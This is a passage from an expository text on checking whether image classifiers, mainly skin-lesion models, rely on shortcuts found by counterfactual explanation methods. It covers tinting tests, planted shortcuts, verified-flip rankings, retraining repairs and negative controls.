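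Forcing the method to find a different counterfactual can also produce unrealistic images, because there may be no other realistic change that flips the prediction. For a classifier that detects smiles, SCE covered the mouth with heavy make-up in one image and drew a black outline around the face in another. Neither image looks enough like an ordinary photograph to show much about how the classifier treats real faces.

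Bender and colleagues (2026) note that blocking also fails when attributes overlap or when one of them affects the whole picture. Skin lesions have both problems. If the first altered image darkens the mole, blocking further changes there could also prevent the method from changing the pigment network or the number of colours.

Their newer method, which edits single directions in a foundation model, is meant to avoid this. For the classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, they ranked directions by how many predictions each one flipped. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as the only irrelevant attribute associated with freight cars, but the ranking included both graffiti and rail tracks. Retraining to remove the reliance on tracks raised the average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This shows that it is risky to reuse a short list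 of shortcuts for a new classifier, though it doesn't prove that anyone overlooked the tracks, since the earlier list may have been complete for the classifier it described.

This ranking can also miss attributes, because the method can't test an attribute that none of its directions corresponds to. The method counts flips, so it can also rank an attribute too low, as flip-based measures did with brown spots in the four-attribute classifier.

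### Photographs outside the sample

If an attribute occurs in 1% of dermoscopic images, a random sample of 100 images, as in the skin-lesion audit, has a 37% chance of not including it. A more common attribute can also go unrecorded. Suppose it is relevant to 5% of the images, the generator changes it in 40% of those, and each of the two dermatologists independently notices the change half the time. There is then a 22% chance that neither dermatologist records it in any of 100 pairs.

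DeGrave and colleagues accept that their audit provides limited information about attributes that rarely appear in the images, such as patches, or about images unlike those they examined. The sample included only melanomas and their benign look-alikes, so the audit was unlikely to reveal attributes that DeepDerm uses for other skin cancers. The researchers also excluded clinical photographs that clearly showed children, so the pairs provide no direct evidence about how the classifiers treat children's skin.

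The kind of image also matters, as ModelDerm's reversed response to pigment shows. The attributes that distinguished DeepDerm from the other classifiers included patchiness in dermoscopic images but erosion or ulceration in clinical photographs. Those that distinguished SIIM-ISIC included white streaks and scale in dermoscopic images but the lesion's shininess in clinical photographs. Auditing only one kind of image would have produced an incomplete list, although differences between the two sets of generators may partly explain why the attributes differed.

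### Would another generator show it?

Retraining a generator from scratch made the same attributes vary again, so DeGrave and colleagues used a single generator for each classifier and image collection. The retraining supports the attributes they found, but it is much weaker evidence about the ones they didn't find.

Retraining may not reveal an attribute that the first run missed. Every run in the audit used the same design, weights and photographs, so any attribute that these settings suppress could be missing every time. Retraining would be a good remedy if the runs were independent. If each run had a 50% chance of revealing an attribute, for example, five independent runs would all miss it only 3% of the time.

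Changing the design may help more. Among the bedroom GANs that Bau and colleagues tested, an older design called WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, trained on the same photographs, produced about the right amount of each, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people. An auditor who used two designs would be more likely to find a missing attribute, but both designs could still miss some of the same attributes.

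A different type of explanation may fail in other cases. Delzer and Bender tested a method that sorts saliency maps into clusters, hoping each cluster would represent one strategy of the classifier. It worked well on the squares. On faces, where gender was correlated with the blond label, they couldn't obtain usable clusters for gender, and the maps often grouped by background colour instead. Yet retraining the same classifiers on counterfactual images from SCE raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of hair and gender from 72.7% to 79.1% for one classifier and from 76.2% to 87.2% for another. Someone who relied on the clusters would have missed a shortcut that the counterfactual images helped to correct.

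The reverse happened with one set of tissue images, in which malignant samples came almost entirely from one hospital and benign samples came equally from two. Retraining on SCE's images left average accuracy at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Three methods that used hospital labels raised the average to between 81% and 82%, so the classifier did have a fault to correct. The failure may come from the retraining rather than the images. The study tested only SCE, which Bender helped to develop, so it can't show whether another counterfactual method would have done better.

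## How can a claim of reliance be checked without trusting the generator?

An auditor who suspects that a generator added a difference between paired images can test that difference without the generator. If a pink tint seems to lower the classifier's score in the pairs, the auditor can tint real photographs and run the classifier on them. This works for anything that a formula can change in an existing photograph or that a person can change in front of the camera. Neither method can change most attributes of a mole, so the auditor has to use weaker checks for those.

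### Tinting real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues tested tint directly on all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images. They used CIELUV, a colour system that describes each pixel by its lightness and two colour coordinates. The first coordinate, $u^*$, runs roughly from green to red, and the second, $v^*$, roughly from blue to yellow. They added the same offset to every pixel and converted the result back into an ordinary image:

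$$(u^*, v^*) \;\to\; (u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the colour of the tint, and the researchers tried a range of angles. They fixed the size of the offset at 20, chosen by eye to make the tint visible but plausible. The formula doesn't change lightness, so it avoids the problem with the brightness tests described earlier, where the conclusion depended on how the researchers darkened the image.

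Photographs tinted pinker got lower scores from DeepDerm and higher scores from Scanoma, which matches the directions in the pairs. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm. This check could have refuted the finding, because tinting would have left the scores about the same if tint were an idle difference and moved them the other way if it were an opposing difference. Luck could explain two matching directions, since guessing would get both right one time in four, but guessing would get all five classifiers right only one time in 32.

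The experiment provides less evidence about the size of the effect. The dermatologists' counts aren't effect sizes, so nobody can check them against the changes in score. An average also doesn't show how much each image's score changed. An average fall of 0.17 could mean that nearly every score fell by about that much, or that half fell by 0.40 while the other half rose by 0.06.

The formula also tints the lesion along with the skin around it. Because the colour shift resembles a digital camera's white-balance correction, DeGrave and colleagues take the result as support for their view that "pinker background skin" reflects lighting or colour balance. The result shows that the classifiers respond to such a shift, but they might also respond to pink skin around an unchanged lesion. An auditor could test this by tinting only the pixels outside the lesion's outline.

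DeGrave and colleagues tested only one attribute, tint, but conclude that the experiment validates the attributes they had identified. Tint is unusually easy to change on its own, so success with it is weak evidence that the pigment network would pass a similar test. An auditor could use simple editing to extend the check to dark corners and ruler markings, adding them to a real photograph with a mask or by pasting.

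### Changing the scene in front of the camera

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious lesion before removing it, so a classifier could learn to treat the ink as a sign of malignancy. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how markings in gentian violet, a purple ink, affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of dermoscopic images, each of 130 melanocytic lesions (moles and melanomas). Healio reported in *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of benign lesions it classes as benign.

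This supports a higher claim on the ladder than a counterfactual pair can. The researchers compared the network's answers with the diagnoses, so they could count false alarms as well as changes in score. False alarms on benign moles increased, so the ink explains errors and not just scores.

A second photograph of the same lesion can differ from the first in angle, focus or light, even if the only deliberate change is the ink. Photographing some unmarked lesions twice would show how much these accidental differences affect the score. If the score typically varies by 0.05 between two photographs of an unmarked lesion, a rise of 0.03 after marking it is not evidence that the ink affected the score.

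Physical changes could also help show whether the classifiers respond to darker skin or to a darker photograph. An auditor could photograph one patient's lesion under a bright lamp and a dim one, or at two exposure settings. Skin tone can't change between the shots, so a consistent change in score would have to come from the light or the camera. If the scores stayed the same, the auditor could rule out exposure for that classifier and would have more reason to suspect skin tone. The auditor couldn't test the effect of a mole's pigment network this way, because no one can change it between shots.

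### Planting a shortcut on purpose

When an auditor can't change an attribute directly, the best alternative is to test the method that found it on a classifier with a planted shortcut, as in the test with small squares described earlier. If the method misses the planted attribute, its failure to find other attributes is weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on them.

One run of such a test can mislead. Bender and colleagues repeated the one with squares four times for each method. They also revised the measure. If $r$ is the dominant rate described earlier, the new score is

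$$e^{-|\ln r|}$$

so a method that changes the background twice as often as it should scores 50%, the same as one that changes it half as often. DiDAE is their own method of editing along single directions in a foundation model.

| Method | Average score over four runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.6% | 31.7 |
| FastDiME | 55.3% | 43.6 |
| SCE | 81.5% | 6.2 |
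| DiDAE | 96.5% | 2.8 |

In the earlier study, DiME never changed the background and FastDiME almost never did. In the repeat, both changed it in some runs but rarely did in others. An auditor who had validated either method with one good run would have trusted it too much.

Bender and colleagues also tested DiDAE on three classifiers, each with a known shortcut, without giving it any information about the shortcuts. The first classifier detected the number 128 in pictures showing up to eight three-digit numbers, and in its training data 128 usually appeared with 713. Of about a thousand directions, those for 128 and 713 ranked first and second, and all the others scored zero. The second classifier distinguished crocodiles from lizards and had learned to use the surroundings. Directions for the animals ranked highest, with directions for the surroundings just below them. The third classifier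 distinguished fireboats from lifeboats and had been deliberately made to rely on jets of water. The direction for water jets ranked first.

Results like these can be used to estimate $d$, the probability that a method shows an attribute the classifier uses, which was missing in the previous section. Three successes in three attempts give only a rough estimate, because a method with $d = 0.37$ would produce that result 5% of the time. At that value, finding no sign of an attribute lowers the chance of reliance only from 50% to 39%. Twenty successes in twenty attempts would make values below 0.86 implausible, and at 0.86 the same finding lowers the chance to 12%. The planted attributes should also resemble the ones the auditor is worried about. A method that finds a tag in the corner of a photograph may still miss a pink tint, so someone auditing skin-lesion classifiers should plant tints,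 hair and rulers.

### Counting only edits that reach their target

The ranking in these experiments has its own safeguard against misleading edits. It starts from a dictionary, a list of directions in a foundation model, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person could name. For ordinary photographs, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions for CLIP, a foundation model made by OpenAI. The procedure then works as follows:

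1. Run the classifier on many real images and record its margin for each, meaning the score for one class minus the score for the other. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from the image's readings along the dictionary directions, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Keep the directions with a nonzero weight.
2. For each image and each remaining direction, change the reading to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, whichever moves the predicted margin towards the other class.
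3. Use the linear formula to predict whether this change is large enough to flip the classifier. If it isn't, skip it.
4. Turn the changed readings into an image and run the real classifier on it. Go on only if the prediction flips.
5. Convert the new image back into readings and check that the one along the chosen direction moved the intended way. If it did, count a verified flip.

The directions with the most verified flips go to the top of the list. In the first step, with $a_i$ for the readings of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its margin, the procedure chooses weights $\beta$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

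$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\beta^{\top}a_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer directions to test. The third step is a single division. If the predicted margin is −1.2 and each unit along a direction adds 0.4, the edit has to move the reading by 3. If real images allow a move of only 2, the procedure doesn't draw that image.

The last two steps change the ranking substantially. For the fireboat classifier, the formula predicted 444 flips along the water-jet direction, but only 92 were verified. The direction with the second-most predicted flips, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted but only 4 verified. An auditor relying on the formula alone would have reported this second direction as a shortcut, with almost no support from actual images.

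The water-jet test is less demanding than it looks because Bender and colleagues planted the shortcut using the same dictionary they later searched to find it. A classifier trained on the original photographs got 99.6–100% right, which left almost nothing to repair. They therefore kept only the fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and only the lifeboats for which it was inactive, leaving 1,406 training images. They describe recovering this direction as a check on the ranking, not a discovery. A shortcut in a real product might have no matching direction in the dictionary.

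The linear formula can also leave out an attribute before anyone tests it. In the sign-change classifier described earlier, hair raises the log-odds by 1 for a pale mole and lowers them by 1 for a dark one. If half the moles are dark and hair is equally common on both kinds, the best linear formula gives hair a weight of zero, so the procedure would never draw an image with more or less hair.

### What the re-encoding check leaves open

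The final check looks only at whether the intended reading went up or down, not at whether other attributes stayed the same. An image changed at random might therefore pass about half the time. For the water jet, 84% of the real classifier's flips passed, well above half, but the check still can't show that the jet caused any particular flip.

The freight-car example shows why this matters. The rail-tracks direction represents something narrower than its name, a view straight down a receding track, and the classifier labels an empty track seen from this angle a freight car. This is good evidence that the classifier can predict "freight car" when none is present. It is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the rails themselves, because these edits often rearrange the whole scene.

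The check also uses the same foundation model that supplied the directions. A generator could pass it by adding a faint pattern that the model treats as rail tracks but a person can't see, much as CycleGAN hid details of aerial photographs in its maps. Taking readings from a different foundation model would make this less likely. An auditor could also compare all the readings before and after each edit and reject any edit that changed another reading more than the intended one.

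Another control would be to make equally large edits along random directions. If 5% of those edits flipped the prediction, a 6% flip rate for the tested direction would not meaningfully distinguish it from a random one.

### Repairing the classifier

If a classifier really relies on rail tracks, training it to ignore them should reduce its errors on photographs where the tracks are misleading. Bender and colleagues test this by adding edited images to the training data with their original labels, the same procedure that they used for blond hair. They measure the result as a gain, the share of errors that the retraining removes:

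$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

A classifier that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy has a gain of 50%, and so does one that improves from 98% to 99%, because the error rate halves in both cases. Accuracy in the 2026 study is the unweighted average over the groups formed by combining class and shortcut, such as freight cars with tracks and passenger cars without tracks, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

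The fireboat classifier gives the clearest result. Retraining raised its average accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%, which cut its error rate by 58.4%. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. A classifier that relied on water jets would mainly get fireboats without one wrong, which fits this pattern. A general benefit from extra training would be more likely to help both kinds of photograph. But the retraining also covered two other directions, so the improvement may not come entirely from correcting a reliance on water jets.

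The evidence for rail tracks is much thinner. The rise of 0.8 percentage points reported earlier is a gain of 21.6%. But before the repair, the classifier had made only one error among 28 freight cars with tracks and one among 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each of the four groups contributes a quarter of the average, so correcting the one freight car would add

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{28} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

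That is slightly more than the whole improvement. Compared with the repair, the 40 verified flips are better evidence that the classifier responds to something in these scenes.

Repair also shows how little a count of flips can mean. Bender and colleagues measured it in their 2025 study for the smile classifier that had learned to use a planted tag:

| Method | Images flipped | Gain |
|---|---|---|
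| ACE | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped more than twice as many images as ACE, but training on DiME's images removed hardly any errors. This fits the earlier finding that most of DiME's changes on this task didn't flip a second classifier's prediction. An invisible change can flip a prediction without giving the classifier any useful training signal about tags.

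In their 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues go further and call gain immune to this kind of failure, but their own results on the squares make that hard to accept as a general rule. DiME produced a flip that carried over for only 8.0% of the images, yet its gain was 69.1%, up from 9.3% in the 2025 study. They acknowledge that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple task. So a high gain shows that some images were useful, but it doesn't show that most pairs were sound.

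A successful repair can also have other causes. The edits may have changed a second attribute that was the real problem, or the extra training may have helped regardless of what the images showed. Retraining a copy of the classifier on the same number of randomly edited images would measure the second effect, and only improvement beyond that would count in favour of the claim. A failed repair doesn't refute the claim either, because the classifier may rely on the attribute even if the retraining didn't stop it from doing so.

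When the classifier is a simple formula on top of a foundation model, an auditor can attempt a repair without generating any images. Bender and colleagues deleted the shortcut's direction from the foundation model's output and retrained the formula on what was left. The gain was 53.4% on the squares and 22.6% for blond hair, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% from retraining on edited images. They attribute the gap to the foundation model spreading a concept over several directions, so that deleting one leaves traces in the others. The smaller gains are still useful for checking a claim of reliance, because no generator could have influenced them.

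Auditors of commercial products often cannot use repair. DeGrave and colleagues extracted both phone apps' networks from the installation files, but nobody has published the networks' training images.

### Comparing with a classifier that can't use the attribute

A negative control repeats the whole procedure in a situation where the finding should disappear. An auditor could train an identical generator to explain a classifier that ignores hair by design, such as one that computes its score from the average darkness of the mole. Any change in hair within those pairs must come from the generator. Suppose dermatologists see a hair difference in 15 of 100 control pairs and in 19 of 100 pairs for the audited classifier. Chance could easily produce a gap of four, so the result would be no evidence that the audited classifier uses hair.

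A classifier with random weights would be easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Its score would still depend on some arbitrary feature of the image, perhaps overall colour, which the generator would find and exaggerate. The score might also vary so little that no realistic change to the image could flip the prediction.

The skin-lesion audit provides a partial control because the generators for its five classifiers had the same settings and photographs. If the photographs alone had caused the differences in pinkness, we would expect pinker skin to appear consistently in either the benign or the malignant versions for every classifier, but it appeared in DeepDerm's benign versions and Scanoma's malignant ones. However, an attribute that a classifier doesn't use could still follow dark pigment if the two occur together in the photographs. It would then switch between the benign and malignant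 versions for a classifier such as ModelDerm, whose response to pigment in dermoscopic images is reversed. A difference between classifiers is therefore more convincing when they respond to pigment in the same way, as DeepDerm and Scanoma do.

An auditor can also compare the pairs with images made without any classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) take two collections of medical images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, and separate what the collections have in common from what is particular to each. They then alter an image by swapping only the particular part. They consider it an advantage that a classifier's biases can't affect the result. Because no classifier is involved, these images can't show what a classifier uses, but they do show which attributes a generator changes when it learns from the data alone. If brown spots differed in 38%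 of such pairs and in 40% of the pairs for an audited classifier, the auditor would have learned about the photographs but almost nothing about the classifier.

### Copying pixel values from real images

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, do without a generator altogether. They argue that explaining one opaque network with another makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible for the result. Their method changes an image that the classifier calls benign, using only pixel values from images that it calls malignant:

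1. For each malignant image, a program called ReX covers different parts of the picture, typically with black, and records which combinations leave the prediction unchanged. By dividing the useful parts further and further, it finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the prediction on its own.
2. Given a benign image, the method picks the malignant image closest to it and lists the pixel values in that image's set.
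3. It places a small rectangle on the benign image, at the position that the set occupied in the malignant one. The user can choose a different position.
4. It moves every pixel in the rectangle a little towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier. It then tries larger moves, and after that larger rectangles, until the prediction flips or the image has changed too much.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 277 skin images and 560 brain scans that two existing classifiers had called negative. They counted a success only if the prediction flipped and the altered image stayed within a set distance of the original. The better of their two versions, which uses pixels that are both sufficient and necessary for the malignant prediction, succeeded on 67% of the skin images and 85% of the brain scans at fairly tight limits. (The limits differed between the two sets.)

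The generative methods in the comparison, GANterfactual and a diffusion model, flipped the prediction for more of the skin images when the limits were looser, but often by changing much of the picture. GANterfactual's altered images were also far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one change and applied it to every image. Both methods ran with their default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison doesn't include Progressive Exaggeration, so it isn't direct evidence about the generators in the skin-lesion audit.

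Removing the generator also means that nothing pushes the altered images to look realistic. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to know what changes the classifier's decision, whether or not the result is medically plausible. But reliance, as used here, concerns the kind of images the classifier receives, and photographs of skin don't normally contain a rectangle of shifted pixels. The search also starts with the smallest possible changes, which are the most likely to produce adversarial flips. Limiting the search to values from real malignant images reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

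The method also discards the arrangement of the pixels. Each pixel moves towards the nearest value on the list, wherever that value was in the malignant image, so the rectangle can become darker or redder but can't acquire a pigment network. The method is therefore better suited to checking claims about colour in a particular place. For example, to check whether a classifier responds to the colour of the skin around a mole, an auditor could keep the rectangle off the mole and record the score after every step, without waiting for the prediction to flip.

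The published procedure can smooth the rectangle's edges after the prediction has flipped and return the image without running the classifier again, so the auditor should score the smoothed version too. The auditor should also fill the same rectangle with values from another benign image. If the prediction flips again, the classifier is probably responding to the patch itself rather than to the values from the malignant image.
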